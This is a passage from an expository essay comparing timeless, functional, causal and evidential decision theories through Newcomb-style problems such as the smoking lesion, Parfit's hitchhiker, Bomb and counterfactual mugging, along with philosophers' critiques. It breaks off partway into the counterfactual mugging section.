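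Such an error can cost money. Yudkowsky adds a third button to Newcomb's problem. Pressing it takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that returns $500 if box B is full. Suppose Omega has filled the box 63 of the last 100 times. A causal agent who treats its act as independent of the prediction puts the chance of a full box at 63% and expects to gain $215 from the bet. But Omega leaves the box empty for people who take both, so the agent loses its $100. It can avoid the loss only if it knows before choosing that it will take both boxes.

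Conditioning isn't enough by itself either. In Drescher's example of the actions worth 7 and 6, the agent reaches its false conclusion partly because it knows its code returns the best action, so knowing the code better doesn't help.

The cut lets the agent keep its knowledge of the code and suppose a different output without combining the two. Drescher accepted that TDT avoids the mistake. He had meant the example to show that anyone who reasons about actions they don't take must specify what to hold fixed, and that the meaning of "if" depends on what they specify.

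### A thousand people and a gene

The smoking lesion problem shows how the two steps work together. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people carry the gene, which affects smoking only by making people more likely to want to smoke. Of the carriers, 80% want to smoke, compared with 20% of the non-carriers. Among people who want to smoke, 90% do, while 10% of those who don't want to smoke do so anyway, perhaps to be sociable.

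| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share who carry the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to smoke, and do | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| Want to smoke, but don't | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Don't want to smoke, but do | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Don't want to smoke, and don't | 90 | 360 | 20% |

Altogether, 370 of the 500 smokers carry the gene, but only 130 of the 500 non-smokers do. To keep the sums short, suppose that every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does, that smoking is worth 1, and that cancer is worth −10. An evidential agent who knows only the totals will abstain:

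- Smoke: 0.74 × (−9) + 0.26 × 1 = −6.4
- Abstain: 0.26 × (−10) + 0.74 × 0 = −2.6

Now suppose that she notices she wants to smoke. Only the first two rows of the table apply to her, and the gene is equally common in both. The desire has screened off the gene from the act:

- Smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Abstain: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

Noticing the desire was bad news, but choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence of the gene, so she smokes. A TDT agent does the same calculation. It conditions on its desire, which is part of its initial state, and raises the probability of the gene from 50% to 80%. It then cuts the output node from its causes, so the probability stays at 80% for both actions. The argument requires only that the gene affects smoking solely through the desire. It works even if the desire doesn't reveal the gene for certain, though Yudkowsky writes as though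 it would.

So far TDT has done no more than Eells's tickle defence, which also relies on the agent noticing its craving. The two differ on Newcomb's problem, where Eells thought an evidential agent would take both boxes. In that problem, a program's choice stays correlated with Omega's prediction even after the program has read all its code and inputs. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* defines the problem so that nothing the agent can find by inspecting itself beforehand screens off its choice from the prediction.

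This gives a practical way to find the difference that Nozick asked for. The agent conditions on everything it knows about how its decision comes about, then checks whether its choice is still correlated with the fact in question. Once the agent knows its desire, its choice is no longer correlated with the gene. Its choice is also no longer correlated with a prediction based on home towns once it takes account of its own home town. The correlation with Omega's simulation remains. The test depends on the agent's knowledge of itself, so it can mislead an agent that has overlooked a common cause.

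Conditioning on every input also creates a problem. If the real agent stands in a green room and Omega simulated it in a blue one, the inputs differ, and so, strictly speaking, do the computations. Yudkowsky replies that the colour almost never matters. An agent in a red room thinks that since the room is red, it will take only box B, and an agent in a blue room reasons the same way from blue. A predictor could run a million simulations with walls of every colour except green, find that 999 in 1,000 take one box, and predict with 99.9% confidence that the agent in the green room will too. Yudkowsky would draw an arrow from the agent's computation to a prediction of this kind, though he calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc".

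### When the agent cannot tell how strong its desire is

In the population above, people either wanted to smoke or didn't. Real desires vary in strength, and someone may know that she wants a cigarette without knowing how much of that desire is due to the gene. Suppose that among the 500 people who want to smoke, 300 of the 400 carriers have a strong desire, while the other 100 carriers and all 100 non-carriers have a mild one. Everyone with a strong desire smokes, as do half of the carriers and half of the non-carriers with a mild desire.

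This group now has 400 smokers, of whom 350 (87.5%) carry the gene. Of the 100 who abstain, 50 carry it. A woman who knows that she wants to smoke, but not how strongly, would still learn something from her choice about whether she carries the gene. An evidential agent in her position expects −7.75 from smoking and −5 from abstaining, so she abstains, which means the tickle defence fails, at least in its simple form.

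A TDT agent still smokes. It conditions on having the desire, assigns an 80% probability to having the gene, performs the cut, and calculates an expected utility of −7 for smoking and −8 for abstaining, as before. So the choice doesn't depend on perfect self-knowledge. However, its 80% forecast may be wrong, because 87.5% of the smokers in this group have the gene. If each packet came with a ticket paying $100 to non-carriers, the agent would value the ticket at $20, although only one in eight smokers in this group would collect. This is the same kind of error that Yudkowsky found in CDT.

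Yudkowsky replied in 2009 that an agent who can't observe its own utility function is "taking a step outside the timeless decision theory as formulated". The restriction is reasonable because the agent needs its utilities to calculate expected utility. A program that can read its own code may meet this condition, but people often don't. Yudkowsky grants that people can be mistaken about their motives, and quotes Lord Acton's remark that power corrupts.

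The 2010 paper gives a more useful answer, which starts with how the correlation could arise. In the chewing-gum version of the problem, if everyone were a causal theorist, or an evidential theorist who noticed the craving, everyone would start chewing as soon as the medical results came out. Chewing would then no longer be a sign of the gene among people who had read the research. To keep the correlation, Yudkowsky has to imagine a population in which carriers and non-carriers of the gene decide in different ways. The non-carriers, who are evidential theorists and don't consult their cravings, avoid gum, while the carriers use another procedure and chew.

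Louie, a member of this population, may not know which of the two procedures he runs. The gene determines which one he runs, but not what either one outputs. If the carriers' procedure output "avoid gum", all the carriers would avoid gum. Avoiding gum would then not be evidence that someone lacks the gene, and more carriers would get abscesses. When Louie thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene", he imagines his own choice changing while everyone else with his procedure goes on chewing, which would require one computation to have two different outputs.

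The same reasoning applies to the strength of desire. A TDT agent smokes whether its desire is strong or mild, because smoking is better in both cases. If it knows this about itself, its smoking isn't evidence that its desire is strong, so 80% is the right forecast. The 87.5% figure reflects the people with mild desires who abstained, and they must have decided differently from a TDT agent.

This answer works only where every strength of desire favours the same act. Suppose a packet costs more than satisfying a mild desire is worth, but less than satisfying a strong one. The agent then has to estimate the strength of its desire before it can choose, and once it has a good estimate it can condition on that. The problem remains unsolved for an agent whose desire biases the calculation without appearing in it as a utility. Such an agent might discover from its own conclusion that the gene had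 influenced its reasoning, and TDT includes no procedure for that.

### Drescher's proposal for choosing the facts

TDT has a fixed rule for which facts to use and which to ignore, but Drescher suggested that the agent could choose the rule. In what he called metacircular decision theory, the agent considers sets of facts that it might leave out when it works out the consequences of its actions. It selects the set that would lead to the best outcome if left out. It then repeats the selection, each time reasoning without the facts it last chose to leave out, until its choice of action stops changing.

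In Newcomb's problem, an agent might leave out the fact that the contents of box B are already settled. An agent that relies on this fact takes both boxes, while one that leaves it out may take only box B. Agents who take one box end up richer, so it seems a metacircular agent should leave the fact out.

Yudkowsky objected in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the agent already needs a decision theory to judge which set of facts "leads to" the best outcome. An agent that starts with CDT at 7 a.m. will switch to reasoning like a TDT agent only where its new code can have a physical effect after 7 a.m. If Omega made its prediction at 6 a.m., the agent will keep using CDT. This mixture is stable because an agent using it sees no reason to change again. Different starting points may therefore lead to different final theories, so the proposal looks more like a test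 of reflective consistency than a complete theory.

Drescher agreed that his proposal was "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct", but he defended its aim. Every decision theory can be stated as an answer to the question of what would be true if a particular agent performed a particular act. CDT's answer includes whatever the act would cause, while TDT's includes whatever follows from the output of the agent's computation everywhere that computation runs. Stating the theories this way lets people compare them and ask which is correct. He thought this mattered because nobody is born using TDT, so people would have to be persuaded to adopt it, perhaps after Omega had already made its prediction. Yudkowsky's 7 a.m. example shows how hard that would be, since a committed causal theorist would reject the argument in exactly those cases.

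### When the past and the laws determine the act

In TDT the agent considers its actual code and supposes outputs that the code may not produce. All but one of these suppositions are logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this and says the agent can reason about them because it doesn't yet know which one is true. He rules out any supposition that the agent can already see is contradictory, such as two faithful runs of one computation giving different results.

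In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment asks what an agent may hold fixed if the past and the laws of nature settle what it will do. He begins with a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. In the bet, you are certain that determinism is true, and you can raise your arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you will keep your arm down.

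| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is about yesterday and the laws, so if you are a causal agent, you give P the same probability *p* whatever you do. Raising your arm is then worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11*p* − 10, so raising it looks $9 better. But if you raise your arm, P must be false and you lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, P must be true and you win $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that you should keep it down.

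According to Kment, the causal agent fails to hold fixed something it is certain of and can't affect, namely that under the laws of nature it will raise its arm only if P is false. It therefore gives weight to a world in which it raises its arm although P is true, and wins $10. On the usual account of what would happen if someone acted differently, that world has the same past as the real one and a tiny violation of the laws. Kment argues that changing this account wouldn't help, because a rival account that keeps the laws intact and lets the past differ gives the wrong answer about a slightly different bet. He proposes instead that the agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and should assess each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with those facts. If raising its arm is compatible with yesterday's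 state and the laws, then P is false, so the agent can expect to lose $1.

Kment proves from these rules that the agent should follow EDT if it is certain that facts beyond its influence determine its act, and CDT if it is certain that they don't. If the agent is uncertain, the value of an option is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values. The weights are the agent's probabilities that such facts do or don't determine its act, given that the option is compatible with them.

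For Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor and an even chance that the box is full, this gives:

| The agent is certain that facts beyond its influence | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Determine its act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't determine its act | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Critics find the jump between the rows implausible. Suppose you believe that the past gives one of your two acts a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The values stay in the second row throughout and change to the first only when you become certain that the past leaves no chance of the other act. Kment answers that the relevant beliefs do change abruptly. While the other act still has a small chance, both acts are compatible with the past, so you learn nothing about the box by assuming that one of them is compatible. Once that chance is gone, only the act you actually perform is compatible, so the same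 assumption gives you much information about the box.

The jump is also less dramatic for someone who is unsure about determinism. If both acts seem equally likely, the weighted average favours one box once the agent gives determinism a probability of about 0.2%. TDT has no such jump, because its advice is based on whether the prediction depends on the computation's output. Yudkowsky thinks a theory's advice should rarely change when a probability moves from very nearly 1 to exactly 1.

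TDT would probably agree with Kment about Ahmed's bet, but for a different reason. What yesterday's state leads to depends partly on the output of the agent's decision computation, so it is natural to treat P as a logical descendant of the decision. The TDT agent therefore holds yesterday's state fixed and varies what it leads to, whereas Kment's agent holds fixed what each possible state leads to and varies its opinion about which one the universe was in.

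The two approaches can disagree about whether to smoke. Kment's result implies that someone certain of determinism should decide as an evidential agent would. If she knows that she wants to smoke but not how strongly, she should abstain, whereas someone certain that nothing determines her act should smoke. A TDT agent smokes in both cases. It is hard to see why determinism should matter to this choice.

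Kment's account also depends on the agent's ignorance of its past. His probabilities range over possible worlds, which contain no logical contradictions. If an agent knew enough about the past and the laws to fix its act, every world it considered possible would contain that act, and the alternatives would have no value to compare. A program that has read all its code and inputs is in this position, even if it hasn't yet worked out what it will do. To compare its options, it needs a way to reason about outputs its code won't produce.

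## Known facts that depend on the decision

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, box B is opaque, so a TDT agent that treats the box's contents as depending on its output isn't contradicting anything it has seen. TDT also applies this rule to facts the agent already knows. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that an agent who knows something about the consequences of its output will "recompute what they would have been if you'd had a different output". An agent may therefore be certain that something happened and still evaluate one of its options as though it hadn't.

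The agent can do this without doubting what it has observed. Someone who has walked through the rain under an umbrella can work out that she would be wet if she had left it at home, while still believing that she is dry. TDT is unusual because the agent reasons this way before it chooses, and because the known fact may predate the choice.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 from an ATM there and give it to her. She can't make it pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The agent is entirely selfish, and whether it pays will have no later consequences. If she has already taken it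 to the city, should it pay?

An agent can honestly promise to pay only if it expects to pay, so the driver is in effect predicting whether it will pay in the city. Let *p* be the probability that she predicts correctly, and let life be worth $1,000,000 and death in the desert nothing.

- An agent that would pay reaches the city with probability *p* and has $999,000 left after paying, so it can expect $999,000 × *p*.
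- An agent that would refuse reaches the city only if the driver makes a mistake, and then keeps everything, so it can expect $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*).

Paying is the better policy when 999,000*p* is greater than 1,000,000 − 1,000,000*p*. This holds when *p*, the driver's accuracy, is above 1,000,000 ÷ 1,999,000, or about 0.5003, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, an agent that would pay can expect $989,010, compared with $10,000 for one that would refuse.

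An agent that conditions on being in the city takes its rescue as given, so paying leaves it with $999,000 and refusing leaves it with $1,000,000. The driver's accuracy no longer affects the calculation. A causal agent refuses because paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent refuses because it knows it was rescued, so refusing is no longer evidence that the driver left it behind. Neither agent can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will leave either of them in the desert 99 times out of 100.

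A TDT agent in the city draws an arrow from its decision computation to the driver's prediction and another from the prediction to the rescue. Its presence in the city is therefore a logical descendant of its choice. When it sets its output to "refuse", it recomputes the prediction and the rescue and concludes that it would most likely have died in the desert, so it pays. Yudkowsky stresses that the agent needs no promise or binding commitment to pay. It would pay even if it hadn't known at the time that the driver was predicting it, as long as it now has good reason to believe that she was.

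### If the driver is never wrong

If the driver predicts perfectly, *p* is 1 and nobody who reaches the city refuses to pay. An agent who knows this and knows it is in the city could deduce that it will pay, so it might seem to have nothing left to decide.

But this deduction would be a poor way to choose. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, an agent doesn't consider an act to which it gives probability zero. An evidential agent with a perfect driver would therefore pay, but only because it couldn't consider refusing. If the driver made one mistake in a trillion, the same agent could consider refusing and would do so. Similarly, an agent that was somehow certain it would take $1 instead of $100 would take the $1, because it would never compare the two.

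The agent therefore has to evaluate refusing even though refusing will turn out to be impossible. Similarly, the driver had to work out in the desert what the agent would do on reaching the city, and that question has an answer even for agents who never get there. If an agent would refuse, the driver leaves it in the desert, and it dies before it can reach the city and refuse.

If the driver is never wrong, an agent in the city can't refuse. To consider refusing, the agent has to suppose that one of these facts is false. A causal agent holds fixed that it is in the city and imagines that the driver made a mistake. A TDT agent holds the driver's accuracy fixed and takes refusing to imply that it is not in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both agents are imagining something impossible, and that the TDT agent, which imagines a different observation, ends up better off. This fairly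 answers the objection that the TDT agent's supposition is impossible. A causal theorist can still say that her agent imagines the right impossible situation, since the agent's act can't change where it is.

### Transparent boxes

In Drescher's original problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects the agent to take just that box after seeing the money. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the other box holds $1,000, and an agent who finds the large box empty takes both.

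| On seeing the million, the agent would | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Large box is full, gets $1,000,000 | Large box is empty, gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | Large box is empty, gets $1,000 | Large box is full, gets $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that conditions on seeing the million compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes, as evidential and causal agents do. A TDT agent treats the million as depending on its choice. When it considers taking both boxes, it works out that the large box would probably have been empty, so it takes only the large box.

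Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is precisely the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. Each average in the table is exactly $1,000 higher than the corresponding one for the hitchhiker, so the required accuracy is again about 0.5003. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people choose differently because the two problems are described differently. We picture money sitting in the box in one story and a death in the desert in the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. If they are right, intuitions about these cases are weak evidence for either side. The hitchhiker is then a less persuasive argument for their own theory too, because people may want to pay partly out of gratitude to the driver.

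They offer other reasons for taking one box. An agent who knew in advance that it would face the problem would commit to leaving the $1,000. An evidential agent would pay not to see the money, as it would in the usual version. But they think these arguments are persuasive because of a simpler one, that agents who would take one box almost always find the million there.

### FDT's formula

FDT gives the same answers by a slightly different calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares set its formula beside one for CDT:

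- **CDT:** argmax over *a* of E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- **FDT:** argmax over *a* of E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

E is the expected value, V is the utility of the outcome, *a* is an available action, and *x* is what the agent has observed. *P* is the agent's probability distribution, and *G* is its graph, which in FDT includes logical as well as causal arrows. ACT is the node for the agent's physical act, and FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the node for the output of this formula when an agent applies it to *P*, *G* and *x*.

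The formulas for CDT and FDT differ in where the agent performs surgery, as those for CDT and TDT do, and in how the agent uses its observation. A causal agent conditions on its observation *x*, while an FDT agent uses it only to determine which node to set. In the transparent problem, the graph has one node for the agent's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one, and the prediction determines which of them controls the agent's body. An FDT agent that sees the million sets the first node but keeps the probabilities it had before it looked, so its sums still include the case in which the box is empty.

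FDT leaves the observation out of its probabilities, and this changes the decision. If an FDT agent set its output to "both boxes" and then conditioned on seeing the million, it would conclude that the predictor had made a mistake. Taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000, so it would take both. One line of the paper's worked example includes the condition "OBS = full", but this must be a slip, since the calculation that follows doesn't use it.

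An FDT agent still responds to evidence. If it sees an empty box, it sets the other node and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which assigns an action to every input it might receive. They think the two versions differ only in problems with several agents.

### Whether TDT and FDT agree

TDT and FDT give the same answers to the hitchhiker and transparent-boxes problems, at least as people usually present them. They can differ in how they treat known facts that don't depend on the agent's output. A TDT agent conditions on these facts, such as the result of the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, but the FDT formula has no step for this.

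They may also disagree about facts that do depend on the output. The driver's luck on this occasion isn't something the agent's decision affects, but the agent can learn about it from being in the city. Suppose that the driver is right 99% of the time, and that the agent thought in the desert that it had only a 0.1% chance of paying. When it finds itself in the city, it should conclude that she probably made a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she predicted correctly is now:

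(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

If the agent keeps this figure while it recomputes the prediction for each output, it calculates that if it paid, the driver would probably have foreseen a refusal and left it in the desert. Paying is then worth about $90,000 and refusing about $910,000, so it refuses, as it expected to. An agent that had considered paying and refusing equally likely would keep the 99% figure, get the same totals as an FDT agent, and pay. Yudkowsky plainly meant a TDT agent to pay, but his 2009 rule doesn't settle whether the agent should learn about the driver's luck before recomputing. FDT avoids the difficulty because its agent never conditions on being in the city.

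Writers on these theories distinguish between them. Yudkowsky and Soares list Yudkowsky's 2010 paper among several sources of ideas "reminiscent of FDT". In 2009 Yudkowsky called UDT "even stranger" than TDT because, as he understood it, a UDT agent ignores every fact except which inputs its computation has received. The FDT formula resembles UDT in this respect. Its advice also depends on what the agent counts as an observation. If the agent has already built the fact that it is in the city into *P*, leaving *x* out of the probabilities doesn't remove that fact.

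### Foreknowledge in causal decision theory

TDT isn't the only theory that recomputes known facts. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers what CDT implies for an agent with foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of a future event that the event itself causes. He imagines an oracle who sees the future as other people see the present. Omega's predictions aren't foreknowledge in this sense, because they come from the agent's earlier state, not its later choice.

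A causal agent first conditions on what the oracle has told it, then works out what each act would bring about in each remaining possible world. In one of Gallow's examples, a pauper is about to go into battle and can spend his life's savings on armour. His chance of surviving is 90% with the armour and 10% without it, and the oracle tells him he will survive. Surviving with his savings is worth 11 to him, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1, and dying without them 0.

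Let *c* be the pauper's probability that he will buy the armour. In the world where he buys it and survives, going without would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. In the world where he doesn't buy it and survives anyway, buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Altogether:

- Buy: 10*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 + *c*
- Don't buy: 2*c* + 11(1 − *c*) = 11 − 9*c*

CDT advises him to buy the armour if he thinks it more than 20% likely that he will buy it. Gallow considers this dependence on the agent's forecast of its own choice a flaw in CDT, but he points out that it also occurs in problems without an oracle.

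The pauper knows that he will survive, but in the world where he buys the armour, he still counts a 90% chance of death against going without it. He recomputes his survival because it is an effect of his choice. In this respect, a causal agent treats a known effect much as a TDT agent treats a known logical descendant. The two agents disagree about the hitchhiker because the rescue depends on the decision only through the driver's prediction, and a causal agent doesn't count that kind of dependence.

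Gallow also discusses rival rules that use the same information in a different order. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock would have the agent perform surgery first and condition on its evidence afterwards. Suppose Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and a lump of coal for the other. You have to put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and the oracle says the one you choose will contain the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should put the sticker on your own gift, because if you suppose you have done so, the oracle's report implies that the toy is yours. Gallow objects that a sticker can't change what Santa packed, so you have no reason to prefer either gift.

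A TDT agent should agree with Gallow, because what Santa packed isn't a descendant of the agent's decision. The case has the same structure as Drescher's example with the digit of pi, with Santa's choice in place of the digit. Under Hitchcock's order of steps, an FDT agent would also lose its reason for taking one transparent box, as the sums with "OBS = full" showed.

The philosopher Reuben Stern proposes another rule, in which the agent holds its foreknowledge fixed while it supposes each act. In one example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, almost nothing else blackens them, and an oracle says your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke. Gallow answers that you know your lungs will blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever you do. If you decide not to smoke, you have good reason to think the oracle was wrong or you misheard. Similarly, if the oracle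 says you will take $1 when you could have $100, you should take the $100.

Gallow agrees with Yudkowsky that knowing a fact is not always a good reason to hold it fixed. But his test is whether the act can causally affect the fact, and paying the driver can't causally affect the rescue. He thinks people often go wrong by confusing control over their evidence with control over the world. This confusion can't explain the hitchhiker's temptation to pay, since the hitchhiker will still believe it was rescued whether or not it pays.

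### Bomb

The best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb, which the philosopher William MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You have to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.

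An FDT agent takes Left. Assuming the simulated agent read the same note, an agent that would take Left almost always finds no bomb and pays nothing, with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. An agent that would take Right pays $100. Taking Left is therefore better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶.

In MacAskill's example, you are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your actions again, so you can't be making such a choice to protect a reputation or prepare for the next predictor. He argues that any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain which state the world is in, and certain what each act would yield, should choose the act that yields most. Here that means paying $100 to stay alive. If reasonable people are never absolutely certain of such things,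 MacAskill says, we can treat a person's evidence as certain or restate the principle for people who are very nearly certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted results of this kind in their paper. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can run a program that would publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that an agent who would refuse will pay. An agent that would refuse then has an expected loss of $900, while one that would pay loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, although refusing will then cost it $1,000,000. It would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%.

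Defenders of taking Left argue that an agent should be judged by how well it can expect to do, not by how it does after an unlikely mistake. Of every trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death, and each of the others saves $100. Some defenders say that by starting with the one who burns, MacAskill is like someone who recommends a terrible lottery because one ticket will win. The comparison isn't quite right, because someone deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket doesn't know whether it will win, whereas the agent in Bomb can see the bomb.

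I think the case is most useful for showing how much a person has to give up to avoid FDT's answer. Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver, since an agent in the city knows it will have $999,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. So anyone who would pay her for FDT's reasons has already rejected the principle and needs another explanation of why it is wrong to take Left. The greater pain in Bomb isn't enough of an explanation, because the expected-utility calculation already includes it.

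### Schwarz's referee report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He thought that it made a significant point but presented and defended it badly, and he recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and Schwarz later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Schwarz's main example is a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay her $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane. He argues that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of your options. He admits this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its view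 from premises the other accepts.

Schwarz's stronger objection is that whether FDT agents do better depends on how we measure success. If we compare agents who have already received the threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. If we compare agents who can see a million dollars in the large transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for its whole lifetime should count this, but he denies that it determines which choice is rational once the agent is in the situation.

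Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a precise definition of fairness.

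Schwarz also points out that an FDT agent can assess an act by considering a world in which it never performs that act. In the blackmail case, the agent values refusing because it would then probably not be blackmailed, but in that world it has no threat to refuse. In the hitchhiker case, refusing to pay looks bad because the agent would have died in the desert, where it has no chance to refuse. In ordinary English, what would happen if the agent refused must include the refusal, so these can't be claims about what would happen if it refused. Schwarz recommends saying plainly that an FDT agent supposes that its decision function has a certain output, not that it performs a certain act. This seems right, and it fits the FDT formula better than some of the paper's wording does.

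In a case he calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that parenthood would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", his father would probably not have had him. Under FDT, he therefore has the child, even though he knows he already exists.

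This is harder to defend than paying the driver. The driver predicted what this particular agent would do, while the father made his own decision using the same theory. An engineer who could design only the son would make him follow causal decision theory, since he would exist either way and have a happier life. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the case isn't fair in their sense because the father's choice falls outside the problem, but they would then have to explain how it differs from the twin's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, which they do count.

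Some readers defended FDT by arguing that the awkward situations can't arise. A commenter under Schwarz's post said that if the blackmailer never made mistakes, no FDT agent would ever be blackmailed. Schwarz replied that he had meant a predictor who is occasionally wrong, so nothing impossible happens in his examples. Another defender suggested that a person who is being blackmailed may be only a hypothetical version of himself, in a situation the real person will never face, and that refusing would make this likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and can do nothing to make himself hypothetical.

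Schwarz thinks a less drastic way to design agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins is to change what they want. A causal agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz doubts that we will often meet that problem. His proposal answers what kind of agent to build for many ordinary purposes. It doesn't settle what a purely selfish agent should do, which is the question in the hitchhiker problem.

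### Judging acts and judging policies

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never say clearly what their theory is meant to evaluate. A theory can evaluate single acts, or it can evaluate characters, rules or decision procedures. The best procedure may sometimes lead to an act that isn't best. A utilitarian, for instance, may think that people do more good by following the rule "almost never lie" than by calculating the effects of every sentence. She can recommend the rule and still say that telling a particular truth did harm. Causal theorists already evaluate the disposition to one-box separately from the act of one-boxing, and they can treat paying the driver the same way.

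Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this separation. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance to do something, it is also rational to do it predictably without being bound. Binding yourself takes foresight and may cost money, and an agent that acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act gets the same benefit without either. They also keep reflective consistency as a test of a rational theory.

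In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends judging each act separately. He discusses a problem from Ahmed in which an agent first takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw that choice. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. Betting that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

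| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that the prediction was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent that trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was right, so it follows the first or third plan. But the fourth plan pays $50 more than the first in both columns, and the second pays $50 more than the third. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists can't consistently say that an agent should avoid choices it knows to be worse than an alternative.

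Schwarz answers that the agent never gets to choose a plan. When it chooses the boxes, it can't control the later bet, and when it bets, it can't change which boxes it took. It should treat its past and future acts much like the acts of other people, and do as well as it can with its current choice. By the same argument, the hitchhiker in the city can't choose what sort of agent it was in the desert.

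An FDT agent wouldn't say it is changing the past either. It treats the choice in the city and the driver's prediction as two results of one computation, and asks which output would be best. Someone may object that a computation can have only one output, so the agent doesn't control it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a deterministic world a causal agent can perform only one physical act, and it too must imagine performing the others. Their reply shows that FDT doesn't need a stranger kind of control than CDT does, but causal theorists can still insist that the agent in the city controls only whether it hands over the $1,000.

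## Whether to give weight to worlds known not to be real

A hitchhiker who pays the driver is at least alive in the world where they pay. In the next case, Omega asks an agent for money after a coin has already been tossed, and the agent could have received a reward for being willing to pay only if the coin had landed the other way.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the case on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of this game before the toss, so you couldn't commit to paying in advance. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will have no other effects.

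Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy:

- An agent that would pay: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- An agent that would refuse: $0

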